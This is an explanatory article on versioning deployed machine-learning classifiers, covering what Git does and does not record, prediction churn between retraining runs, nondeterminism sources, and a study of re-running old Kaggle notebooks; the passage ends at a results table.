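# Model versioning for machine-learning classifiers: why version control of code does not capture a deployed model

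## What a deployed classifier consists of and what Git records

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a loan application as a likely default or a likely repayment. To build a classifier with machine learning, a training program reads past cases with known outcomes, finds numerical values that fit them, and saves those values in a file. The organisation that uses the classifier loads the file on a server and runs new cases through it. Model versioning means tracking which classifier was in use at a given time and what was used to make it.

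Most software teams track changes to their programs with Git, a version control system that dates from 2005. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which over 95% of professional developers named Git as their main version control tool. A Git history shows which lines of source code changed, when, and who changed them. But much of a classifier's behaviour comes from numbers that training derived from data, and teams usually keep those numbers outside Git.

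In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) describe a training script as a "symbolic" artefact, whose behaviour a competent reader can infer from its contents. They argue that a trained model differs because nobody can infer its behaviour from inspection alone. That claim is too strong for a model with two parameters, but it holds for one with millions.

### The classifier as a function

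Let x be the raw input, for instance a loan application as the applicant filled it in. A deployed classifier first applies a preprocessing step g, which fills in blanks, rescales quantities and turns words into numbers. It then computes a score s, using learned parameters θ. Finally it compares the score with a threshold t:

f(x) = 1 if s(g(x); θ) ≥ t, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

People tend to use the word "model" for s and θ alone, which leaves out two of the places where behaviour can change. One is the threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating a probability from the decision about what to do with it. It compares the first to asking how likely rain is and the second to asking whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library predicts the positive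 class when the probability is greater than 0.5. (The formula above uses "at least", which makes a difference only when a score is exactly on the threshold.) In the documentation's insurance example, the threshold that best serves the business is around 0.02, which leads to very different decisions from the same probabilities.

The preprocessing step g often contains learned values too. If it replaces missing numbers with the average from the training set, that average comes from the data, just as θ does. The model artefact, meaning the saved file or files that a server loads to make predictions, may not include this average, so a team that has saved θ can still lose it.

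Training produces θ, and the process has five inputs:

θ = A(code, data, settings, environment, randomness).

The code is the program that reads the data, sets the form of s and runs the fitting procedure. The data scientist Emily Gorcenski distinguishes it from the implementation code that serves predictions (Gorcenski, in *Data Versioning*). Both programs run g, so they have to compute it the same way. If the training program fills blanks with an average and the serving program fills them with zero, the deployed classifier differs from the one the team tested.

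Data can change in its values or in its schema, the set of fields and their meanings, and Gorcenski treats the two as separate things to version. Either can change without anyone on the team editing a file. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an outside supplier may alter its cleaning procedure, which then changes the next training set with no version number to mark the difference. A new rule for routing or retrying data transfers can also alter which records arrive, even when the sources and the training code stay the same. Labels can change too, because they depend on the instructions annotators received and on how the team settled disagreements.

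Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate or the number of layers in a neural network. Git records those written in the training script, but not those kept in a configuration file outside the repository or typed on the command line.

The environment is the set of library versions, operating system, drivers and hardware on which code runs. It can be large. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference collection of 48 open-source projects for building and serving AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rose to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies were included. A small loan classifier needs far fewer packages, but it still depends on code that its owners did not write.

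The environment also affects both training and every later prediction, although it does not appear in the formula for f(x). scikit-learn's *Model persistence* warns that a model saved under one version of the library might load under another, but that this is unsupported and could give different results or crash the program.

Randomness, the last input, includes the order in which the program shuffles the examples and often the starting values of θ.

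### How Git stores a version

Git keeps a small database of objects and names each one by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. The manual of the Git project shows this with the text "test content". Git puts a header in front of the text, giving the object's type and size, and applies a function called SHA-1 to the whole. The result is a 40-character string beginning d670460b. The same text always gives the same string, and an edited text gives a different one. (Git 3.0 changes the default for new repositories to a newer function, SHA-256, according to the Git project's list of breaking changes.)

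A "blob" holds the contents of one file, without its name. A "tree" is a directory listing that pairs names with the hashes of blobs and other trees. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project. It holds the hash of the top-level tree, the hashes of any parent commits, and the author, date and message. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) sets out to correct the common belief that a commit is a set of changes. Git works out the changes only when someone asks for them. It compares the trees of two commits, skips every entry whose hashes match, and compares the remaining files line by line.

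Each hash depends on everything beneath it, so a commit hash pins the full contents of the snapshot, meaning that it always refers to one fixed version. A branch name such as "main" is a small file containing the hash of the latest commit, and Git rewrites the file with each new commit. A deployment record that gives the commit hash therefore identifies the code much better than one that gives only "main".

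Git can store a model artefact or a dataset, since a blob can hold any bytes. In practice, though, its line-by-line comparison is not useful for a binary file of parameters, which has no meaningful lines. Git Large File Storage, an extension that moves big files to a separate server, does not solve this. As Kandpal and colleagues note, it can show only that two saved models are not bit-for-bit identical. Finding out which parameters changed, or by how much, requires another tool.

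File size is the more familiar obstacle. Git stores a new object whenever a file changes. It can compress similar versions against each other, but this works poorly for binary files that are already compressed. Git's design notes, *large-object-promisors*, report statistics from repositories on the hosting service GitLab, where files above 1 MB took up more than 75% of the disk space. Removing such a file later may require rewriting the project's history. GitHub warns users about files above 50 MiB and blocks those above 100 MiB unless users store them with the large-file extension.

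These limits are reason enough to keep the parameters of a large neural network out of Git. A classifier that works on a few dozen columns of a table may have parameters that fit in a text file of a few kilobytes, so the limits are a weaker reason to leave that file out. A team that does so is probably acting out of habit.

### What teams leave outside the repository

Standard advice encourages the habit, mostly for good reasons. Cookiecutter Data Science, a template for data projects maintained by the consultancy DrivenData, lists the data folder in a file called .gitignore by default, so Git skips the folder. DrivenData's *Opinions* argues that raw data should never change and so does not need version control in the way code does. The template also keeps passwords and configuration variables in a file that Git skips. IBM's guidance for data scientists treats a trained model as a build product,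 like a compiled program, and IBM's *Versioning* recommends uploading it to a separate store for binary files.

Kandpal and colleagues write that in research, Git usually holds the code that defines the model, fetches the data and sets the training configuration, so anyone who wants the parameters has to train the model again. Not every team keeps its old models elsewhere. In the interviews for *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), some participants said they stored only key versions, because of limited resources or a lack of interest in the earlier ones. The same review cites a team that could not store model versions at all because of strict rules on patient data and a lack of isolated in-house hardware.

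The threshold may be stored in the code or outside it. The Twelve-Factor App's *Config*, part of a widely cited set of rules for web software, requires developers to keep configuration separate from code so that they can change it between deployments without editing the program. It defines configuration as whatever is likely to vary between deployments, such as database addresses and passwords. Internal settings that do not vary between deployments stay in the code, and by that definition so does a threshold that is the same on every server. But a lender may want its risk staff to adjust the threshold without waiting for engineers, in which case the threshold is stored in a settings database and Git does not record changes to it.

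### An invented loan example

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on one quantity, the debt ratio d, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. Its model estimates the probability of default as σ(−2 + 4d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The learned parameters θ are −2 and 4. The bank flags an application when the probability is at least 0.5, which happens when d is at least 0.5. If an applicant leaves the debt ratio blank, preprocessing fills in the mean debt ratio from the training set.

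One applicant leaves this input blank, so the classifier fills in the training-set mean, 0.45. The score is σ(−2 + 4 × 0.45) = σ(−0.2), or 0.450, and the bank does not flag the application. Later, a scheduled job refreshes the data and writes a new mean, 0.55, to a file outside the repository. The same application now scores σ(0.2), or 0.550, and the bank flags it. A real refresh would often lead to full retraining, which would also change −2 and 4, but the example keeps them fixed to isolate the effect of one preprocessing value.

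Suppose the engineers then restore the first mean, and a risk manager lowers the threshold to 0.4 in the settings database. The probability returns to 0.450, but the bank flags the application because the threshold is now lower. The table also includes the case where both changes apply.

| Mean filled in for a blank ratio | Threshold | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.450 | not flagged |
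| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.550 | flagged |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.450 | flagged |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.550 | flagged |

The classifier runs from the same commit in all four rows, so an investigator who had only the full Git history would conclude that it had not changed.

The two changes have the same effect on this applicant but not on others. The new mean affects only applicants who left the field blank, but the lower threshold affects everyone with a debt ratio between about 0.40 and 0.50, including those who completed the form. To find and reconsider the affected cases, a bank would need to know which change had happened.

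### Why evaluation results belong in the record

A team normally decides whether to deploy a classifier by looking at its score on a test set, so that score is part of the explanation of why a given version went live. It is easy to record badly. An entry such as "F1 = 0.88" means little without the model artefact that produced it, the test set, and the exact definition of the metric. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that were truly positive, with recall, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flagged.)

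A classifier's score depends on the data used to test it, even when nothing else differs. A worked example in scikit-learn's threshold guide fits a classifier and computes an F1 of 0.88 on the data used for fitting. Cross-validation during fitting, which scores each portion of the data with a model that did not train on it, gives 0.86. Both figures are correct, but someone who compared one version's 0.88 with another version's 0.86 could mistake a change in evaluation method for a decline in performance.

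Metric definitions also have hidden parts. The same guide warns that the library's metrics have default parameters, notably the class that counts as positive. In another invented example, 10 of 100 loan applicants default, and the classifier flags 10 people, 6 of whom are among the defaulters. The same predictions on the same test set give two different F1 scores, depending on the positive class. With defaulting as the positive class, precision and recall are both 6/10, so F1 is 0.60. With repayment as the positive class, both are 86/90, so F1 is 0.96.

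Some metrics also do not reflect changes that matter to applicants. The ROC curve plots the rate of correct flags against the rate of false alarms across all possible thresholds, so moving the threshold does not alter it. If the bank in the loan example had tracked only the area under that curve, its records would have shown no difference when the manager lowered the threshold to 0.4.

### Re-running, retraining and explaining a change

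People who ask for a "reproducible" model may have any of three aims in mind, and each needs different records.

Re-running a model means loading its saved artefact and computing its predictions again. When an applicant disputes a decision, the bank needs to re-run the model that made it. To do so, the bank must still have the parameters, the mean and threshold in force on the day of the decision, the original application, and an environment in which the artefact loads and behaves as before. It does not need the training data.

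*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a tool for part of this job. When someone saves a model, the tool writes a small companion file with the model's hash, the Python version and the versions of selected packages, and it checks all of these before anyone loads the model again. The hash and version checks are independent, since a model file can stay identical while the installed libraries change. The tool behaved as specified in 14 controlled scenarios, which included relevant library changes, unrelated ones and no change. A mismatch shows only that a version differs, and the predictions may still be the same. The check can also miss changes to values stored outside the saved file. If the bank keeps its mean and threshold there, as in the loan example, the check would pass in every row of the table.

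Retraining means producing a new model artefact from the recorded code, data and settings. A bank needs to do this when a library is no longer supported, or when it finds faulty records in the training set and wants to remove their influence. scikit-learn's documentation lists what to save for retraining: a reference to an unchanging snapshot of the training data, the source code, the versions of the library and its dependencies, and the cross-validation score. The stated goal is to rebuild a "similar" model and check that its score falls in the same range as before. This is a modest standard, because two classifiers can have the same overall score and still disagree about a particular applicant.

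Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the other. Dhekne states that matching package versions do not establish that anyone could retrain an equivalent model. Conversely, a bank that kept its code and data but deleted the old artefact could build a similar classifier and still be unable to prove what the old one computed for the applicant who complained.

Explaining a change means finding out why two versions treat the same input differently. This is the most demanding aim because it requires a complete record of both versions and the ability to swap one component at a time. Even then, there may not be a single cause. In the last row of the loan table, restoring only the old mean or only the old threshold leaves the applicant flagged. Either change was enough to flag the applicant, so a complete explanation has to mention both.

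An explanation also depends on knowing which version handled which case. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a question-answering system whose answers get worse during two weeks in which its search index, output filter and instructions all change. Unless the operator logged the component versions behind each response, there is little evidence of which change was responsible. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 language models, makes it a design rule that a manifest stored beside the parameters identifies the version, while the served name and network address identify only the entry point. Each stage of training writes its file paths, key settings and upstream links into a manifest as soon as it finishes.

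Timing matters because provenance, the record of which data, code, settings and environment produced a model artefact, is hard to recover later. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that nobody can reconstruct it after the fact, since repeating the training would not give the same parameters. The *SLAI T-Rex* system lets engineers register older runs, but only from configuration snapshots and saved models that still exist.

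### What the disagreement is about

Practitioners generally hold that a history of the source code is not enough. Sato, Wider and Windheuser (2019), in *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning*, wrote that machine-learning applications change along three axes: code, model and data. Gorcenski counted four by splitting data into values and schema. Zhou (2019), in *Versioning ML Models & Data in Time and Space*, added hyperparameters and infrastructure to the list. Thoughtworks' *Continuous delivery for machine learning (CD4ML)* (2020) stated that version control must include data, models and parameters as well as code.

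Git can also record more than it did in the loan example. A commit can contain the hash of a dataset or model artefact stored elsewhere, and existing tools automate this. It can contain a text file that fixes every library version, as well as a threshold and a mean. If the bank had made its server read both values from a committed file, each change in the example would have required a commit. A defender of Git can fairly blame the bank's working practices rather than the software.

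A hash in a commit identifies a file but does not preserve it. If someone deletes the dataset, nobody can retrain the model from the hash. A commit also describes what a team meant to deploy, so confirming what the server actually loaded requires a record from the running server.

Practitioners disagree more about what to keep and where to keep it. DrivenData advises against saving multiple versions of raw data because it assumes that raw data do not change. Gorcenski assumes that data change all the time, and concludes that a team must be able to retrain on the data as they stood at any past date. Gorcenski's assumption is the realistic one for a lender that regularly refreshes its training set. Practitioners also disagree, to a lesser extent, about where to store model artefacts. Sato and colleagues store theirs with the same tool that tracks their data, while IBM calls that bad practice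 because it mixes inputs with outputs. Either arrangement works as long as each artefact stays linked to its data.

Teams have uneven incentives to keep such records. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems*, Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues (2023) asked 13 experienced practitioners at the travel company Booking.com to score 41 working practices against a list of quality goals, from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (fully addresses the need). Data versioning had a median score of 3 for traceability and 0 for deployability. A team under pressure to ship gets no immediate benefit from versioning its data, and the problems caused by skipping it appear later, often for somebody else.

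## Retraining experiments: the same code and data, different classifiers

Even if a team has the original code, settings, training data and library versions, retraining may produce a classifier that treats some people differently from the old one. Researchers have measured how often this happens by retraining a model many times on the same data and comparing the predictions.

### Churn

The usual measure is churn, the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different answers. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, define it as a probability. In the notation of the previous section, for two classifiers with learned parameters θ₁ and θ₂,

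churn(θ₁, θ₂) = P[f(x; θ₁) ≠ f(x; θ₂)],

where x is a random input from the population that the classifiers serve. In practice, researchers count disagreements on a test set.

Accuracy limits churn only loosely. Two classifiers can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Suppose two classifiers are each 95% accurate on 1,000 cases, so each makes 50 errors. Churn is 0 if they give the same wrong answers on the same 50 cases, and 10% if they have no errors in common, because they then disagree on 100 cases. Two versions recorded as 95% accurate could therefore have any churn from 0 to 10%.

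Churn compares only final answers, so it can miss differences in the scores behind them. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) argue for comparing those scores in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*. Two loan classifiers could agree on every applicant at a threshold of 0.5 and disagree on many once a manager lowers it to 0.4.

### Where the randomness comes from

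Most of these experiments use neural networks, whose learned parameters are called weights. Training starts from random weights because parts of the network that started with identical weights would learn the same things. The program then shuffles the training examples and splits them into small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many. The order of the examples matters because each adjustment starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Training an image classifier often includes augmentation, which means randomly cropping or flipping the pictures to get more variety from the same data.

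Initial weights, data order and augmentation all depend on a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A team can write the seed into the training script, and Git will record it. A script may need more than one seed. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, had to set three, two in TensorFlow and one in NumPy.

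Arithmetic is a further source of variation, and it has no seed. Computers store a number to a limited precision, about seven decimal digits in the common single-precision format, and round after each addition. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with 10⁸, 10⁻⁶ and −10⁸:

- (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0, because the tiny number vanishes when the computer rounds the first sum.
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

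A graphics processor, or GPU, splits a long sum among many processing units. In the fastest mode, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order varies from run to run, which changes the last digits of the total. GPU designs also vary in how they split the work. *Verde* (2025) explains that the number of cores and the amount of memory affect the order of the additions, so two GPU models can give different results for the same program.

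These differences are tiny. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Such differences do not average out over a long training run.

### Experiments that isolate one source at a time

The early experiments, from 2020 and 2021, mostly used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and ResNets, a common family of image-recognition networks. The software has changed since, but the experimental designs are still the clearest available.

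Morin and Willetts trained a ResNet on a rented cloud GPU, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different seeds. With the same seeds, only the GPU's arithmetic could vary. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.020 with the same seeds and 0.027 with different ones. The paper presents the ratio, 74%, as the GPU's share of the variation. Shares are better calculated from variances, because variances add up when causes are independent, and squaring the ratio gives a share of about 55%. If the standard deviations are fractions, they are 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, roughly ten times the spread that Summers and Dinneen found on the same images, so the ratio is safer to rely on than the absolute numbers.

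Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn directly on both a GPU and an ordinary processor (CPU). They trained a ResNet five times in each setting. On the CPU with nothing fixed, accuracy was about 92% and churn was 8.0%. The table gives churn when they fixed one or both sources of seeded randomness. "Data order" here includes augmentation.

| Held fixed across runs | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
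|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Data order | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 3.7% |

With everything fixed, the CPU runs gave identical weights. On the GPU, the weights began to diverge within 100 training steps, and the finished classifiers disagreed on about one image in 27.

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when only the GPU library's arithmetic varied. Varying every source at once gave 10.7%. They then fixed every source and changed a single first-layer weight before training by the smallest amount the computer can represent. Disagreement was still 10.6%, so this tiny change had about the same effect as varying every source.

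In one such pair, the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.2 percentage points after the first epoch and by 10 points after the third. By the end both were about 90% accurate, but their weights differed. The training process amplifies any difference, so the size of the initial disturbance hardly matters. This undermines dividing the variation into shares, as Morin and Willetts did, because if each source alone can produce nearly all of it, the shares add up to far more than 100%.

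The two 2021 experiments differ on how much of the usual churn arithmetic alone produces. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found about half, while Summers and Dinneen found nearly all of it. The length of training may explain the difference. Jordan repeated the test in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023), using networks trained for different lengths of time. After one epoch, varying a single source gave 25–40% less spread in accuracy than varying all three seeds. After 64 epochs, varying one source gave as much spread as varying all three. Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether initial weights or data order matters more, as Banerjee and colleagues note, so a ranking from one network may not apply to another.

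The hardware's contribution to differences between training runs can be avoided in some set-ups, though not in the one used by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who called it unavoidable. Jordan's training program produced the same network every time when all three seeds were fixed. Summers and Dinneen switched off the library's nondeterministic operations to make GPU training repeatable, so that they could test the effect of changing one weight.

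### Why the average stays still while individual answers move

In most of these experiments, retraining barely changed the networks' accuracy. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks whose accuracy averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but any two disagreed on about 15% of images.

Retrained versions of a classifier can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on individual cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 10,000 past applicants. Every retrained version gets 9,000 clear cases right. The other 1,000 are borderline, and each version has a 50% chance of getting each one right, independently of the other cases and versions. Every version then makes about 500 errors, so its accuracy is close to 95%. The number of errors typically deviates by only about 16, or 0.16 percentage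 points, because chance successes and failures largely cancel out. Yet any two versions disagree on about half of the borderline cases, a churn of 5% across all applicants, so a borderline applicant's result depends on which training run the lender deployed.

Jordan found that trained networks behave much as if their errors on different images were independent. Across 60,000 training runs of 64 epochs each on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. If errors were independent, with a separate error probability for each image, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points. In one pair of test images, 36% of the networks labeled the first correctly and 61% labeled the second correctly. Both labels were correct in 21.8% of the networks, almost exactly the product of the two rates.

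This changes the meaning of a small improvement in accuracy. The luckiest and unluckiest of Jordan's runs differed by 1.4 points, which looks like a difference in quality. To check, Jordan split the test images into two halves and took the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half they beat the average by just 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy over the whole population of similar images was 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the test set. Most of the difference between runs therefore came from the limited size of the test set. For a classifier with two categories, Jordan derives an approximate formula under a calibration assumption:

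variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test cases).

With a 5% error rate and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is about half a percentage point. A team that retrains a classifier and sees its score rise by that much has little reason to think the new version is better.

The same assumption leads to a rule of thumb, which Jordan credits to Jiang and colleagues (2021), that the expected churn between two training runs equals the error rate. The rule fits Bhojanapalli and colleagues' measurements well on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes (27% error, 27% churn), but poorly on ImageNet (24% error, 15% churn). The rule gives a first guess at best, and a team can measure the actual churn by training twice.

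Jordan also found cases in which retrained networks varied more in quality. When 1,000 ImageNet networks classified sketches instead of photographs, the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 percentage points. Among 50 such networks, one would expect to find a pair that differ by more than a point. The standard deviation was higher still, at 2.08 points, for BERT-Large, a language model, after further training on a small task. The sketch result matters because deployed classifiers often receive inputs that differ from their training data. On those inputs, two versions that looked equally good in testing may differ in quality as well as in their individual answers.

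### Differences between groups

Churn can affect some groups more than others. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network to predict income from US census data. They measured the gap between men and women with average odds, a metric that averages the differences between the groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

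The experiment included 50 training runs with everything random, 50 with only the initial weights varying, and 50 with only the data order varying. The gap varied widely, while the overall F1 score varied much less. Nearly all of the variation came from data order. Runs that shared a data order but started from different weights had closely matching gaps throughout training, with an average correlation of about 0.94.

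Ganesh and colleagues trace the gap between groups to the last few batches before training stops. Those batches move the predictions for under-represented groups more than those for everyone else, so the gap changed considerably from one epoch to the next even within a single run. This is compatible with Summers and Dinneen's finding that initial weights alone produced the full amount of churn, because churn and the gap between groups are different quantities.

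The team could narrow the gap with little effect on overall performance by choosing the order of the data for one final epoch. Someone with bad intentions could use the same method to widen it. In either case, the source data and the model's design would be unchanged. A fairness score therefore applies to only one model artefact, and a team should not carry it over to a retrained version without measuring again. Recording the number of runs also helps, since the best of 50 will look fairer than a typical one.

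### Tabular and clinical classifiers

Researchers use CIFAR-10 because it is small enough to train on thousands of times. The image experiments show that churn occurs and explain why, but they do not show how much to expect at a bank or a hospital, where classifiers are often simpler and work on tables of numbers. They also hold the data fixed, whereas an organisation usually retrains because it has new data.

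In a study closer to practice, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared neural networks with logistic regression, the type of model in the loan example. They retrained each model 100 times and measured churn for each person as a flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put the person on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

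The table shows their results on simulated data with five inputs and 5,000 training cases, when only the random seed changed. Both columns cover people whose true risk was near the decision threshold of about 0.53.

| Model and training method | Flip rate, true risk 0.4–0.5 | Flip rate, true risk 0.5–0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L-BFGS | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 10.1% | 13.4% |
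| Neural network, one hidden layer | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 6.9% | 11.1% |

All four were about 74% accurate. L-BFGS is a standard fitting method that uses the whole training set at every step. Logistic regression has a single best solution, and L-BFGS finds it every time from the same data. If the bank in the loan example fitted its classifier's two parameters this way, retraining on the old data with the same software would reproduce the classifier.

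Miller and Blume emphasise that neural networks are less stable than logistic regression, but in their table, logistic regression trained on random batches flipped more often near the threshold than either neural network, although the networks flipped more with only 500 training cases. The training method mattered at least as much as the type of model, and a record that lists only "logistic regression" omits the training method.

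The exact method lost its advantage when the training data changed. When Miller and Blume drew a fresh sample of 5,000 cases for each run, classifications near the threshold flipped 10–12% of the time with L-BFGS logistic regression and 16–17% with the larger network. They describe the effect of random seeds on neural networks as comparable to that of new data. This overstates the effect of seeds for the small training set, where predicted risks for people near the threshold ranged over 14 percentage points across seeds and 49 across samples.

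A repeat of the experiment used records from a trial of heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days. Neural networks again gave more variable risk estimates than logistic regression. But much of the variation was among patients whose estimated risk was far above the decision threshold of about 7%, so it did not change their classification. The number of decisions that change therefore depends on how many people are near the threshold, which an organisation can find out only from its own cases.

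There is less evidence on other common methods for tabular data. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that random forests, which combine many decision trees, depend on the seed because each tree uses a random selection of cases and inputs. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tests models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Two popular tree-based programs, XGBoost and CatBoost, ran on a GPU with all seeds fixed, and their accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points between runs. Average performance was therefore stable, but this doesn't show how many customers got a different prediction, since new errors can cancel out corrected ones.

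A classifier's performance on rare conditions can vary between training runs much more than its average performance does. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained a heart-rhythm classifier with 20 different seeds for the initial weights. The area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), averaged across all rhythms, varied by 4 percentage points between seeds. For one rare arrhythmia, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. The test set had only 14 examples of that arrhythmia, so a few changed scores could account for much of the range. A hospital with so few examples would have trouble telling a good version from a bad one.

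### Reducing churn by averaging

A team can reduce churn without controlling every source of randomness, most simply by training several models and averaging their predictions. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, disagreement fell from 10.7% between single networks to 4.1% between groups of five and 2.0% between groups of twenty, but training took five and twenty times as much computation. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proposes a related method called bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data. The paper defines stability in terms of predictions for individual cases instead of average accuracy.

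Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks together, penalised differences between their predictions, and kept one network. This lowered churn on ImageNet from 15.2% to 11.5% and raised accuracy slightly, but doubled the training computation. All of these methods leave some churn, so a team can't discard the old model artefact and rely on any of them to recreate it.

### Exact repetition and its cost

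Deterministic training is meant to produce the same weights, down to the last bit, from the same inputs. Shkolnikov achieved this for the heart-rhythm network by calculating the initial weights from a formula, ordering the batches by a fixed rule, and avoiding GPU operations that can add numbers in a different order each time. Independent runs on the same hardware produced files with identical hashes.

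The overhead of making training runs reproducible depends on how much may change between them. Most recent measurements come from language models, which are far larger than a typical classifier. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems and introduces one that gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 training steps.

| System or setting | What can change between runs | Reported cost |
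|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with deterministic GPU library (Summers and Dinneen) | Nothing | About 15% slower |
| One step of language-model training, the attention backward pass (Qiang and colleagues) | Nothing | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| EasyScale, image networks (cited by Rhyner and colleagues) | Type of GPU | 236% overhead |
| CertiSum, language models | GPU maker and division of work among GPUs | 12–61% more time per step on larger inputs |
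| OPEN-1B, language model (cited by Rhyner and colleagues) | Type of hardware | 5.2–6.8 times the runtime |

The figures use different baselines, so they give only a rough ranking. EasyScale's overhead was below 1% when the GPU type stayed the same. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that outsiders can repeat and check, and reports that the run used its chips about a tenth as efficiently as an optimised system without exact repetition. Even a large percentage overhead adds little time for a classifier that trains in minutes on a CPU, so exact repetition would be practical for many owners of small tabular models.

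Exactly repeatable training makes a model's record easier to check. If retraining from the recorded commit, data and settings produces a file with the same hash as the deployed one, the record is almost certainly right. But borderline decisions remain just as arbitrary, because many other classifiers would be equally accurate, and correcting a single entry in the training data could make the same program produce one of those instead.

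A failed match is harder to interpret. PyTorch, a library for neural networks, has a deterministic mode that raises an error when no repeatable version of an operation exists. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), this mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. An investigator with a newer release or a different GPU could follow an accurate record exactly and still get a different hash.

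## Re-execution studies: old code in later software environments

An organisation that returns to old code after a few years usually has newer libraries and often different hardware. Several research groups have measured the effect of such changes by collecting old programs and running them again. Most of these studies use Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, its output and written commentary, because researchers can compare the new output with the saved output. Running such a notebook usually trains a new model, so these studies test retraining, not loading a saved model.

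### How unchanged code stops working

Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, describe a notebook from a December 2021 Kaggle machine-learning competition. The notebook uses XGBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees, to sort cases into seven classes, which the dataset numbers from 1 to 7. Newer versions of XGBoost accept only class labels that are consecutive integers starting from 0, so the same notebook with the same data stops with an error at the training step.

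*PCREQ* (2025), which presents a tool for finding compatible library versions, describes similar failures. Upgrading scikit-learn from version 0.18.1 to 0.24.0 removes a module of classification metrics, so a project that imports it fails in its opening lines. Another project fails during evaluation because the new version of a library raises an error over a separator tag among the labels, which the old version ignored when calculating a classification report.

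### The Kaggle study

Jin and colleagues studied how common such failures are using notebooks from Kaggle. Participants there submit predictions and receive a score on test cases whose answers are hidden, so each old notebook has a score to reproduce. They collected 51,743 notebooks from 75 competitions, dating from September 2016 to May 2025. They kept those that were written in Python, had run successfully on Kaggle with a non-zero score, took no more than 600 seconds, and used only the competition's own data.

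Filtering left 12,106 notebooks. The filters remove many causes of failure unrelated to software versions, such as an outside dataset that has disappeared. They also favour short, simple notebooks, so the success rate for all Kaggle notebooks may be lower. The sample includes successive versions of the same notebook, so one broken import can count several times.

The team ran each notebook in a container based on Kaggle's current official image. A container image is a snapshot of a file system that holds a program's libraries and system files, and a container is a running copy of it. The team let the notebooks continue past errors because some errors, such as a failed chart, need not affect the predictions.

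Each notebook ran up to ten times, since randomness in training can change the score even in a fixed environment. A one-sample t-test then compared the new scores with the Kaggle score:

t = (m − c) / (s / √n),

where m is the mean of the new scores, s their standard deviation, n the number of runs and c the Kaggle score. If the test found no significant difference at the 5% level, the notebook counted as reproducible. The test does not work when every run gives the same score, because s is then zero. In those cases the team accepted any score within 10% of the original.

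| Outcome | Current environment | Libraries rolled back to submission date |
|---|---|---|
| Score reproduced, no errors | 1,271 | 972 |
| Score reproduced, some errors | 1,900 | 515 |
| Predictions produced, score not reproduced | 2,046 | 2,717 |
| No usable file of predictions | 6,592 | 7,313 |
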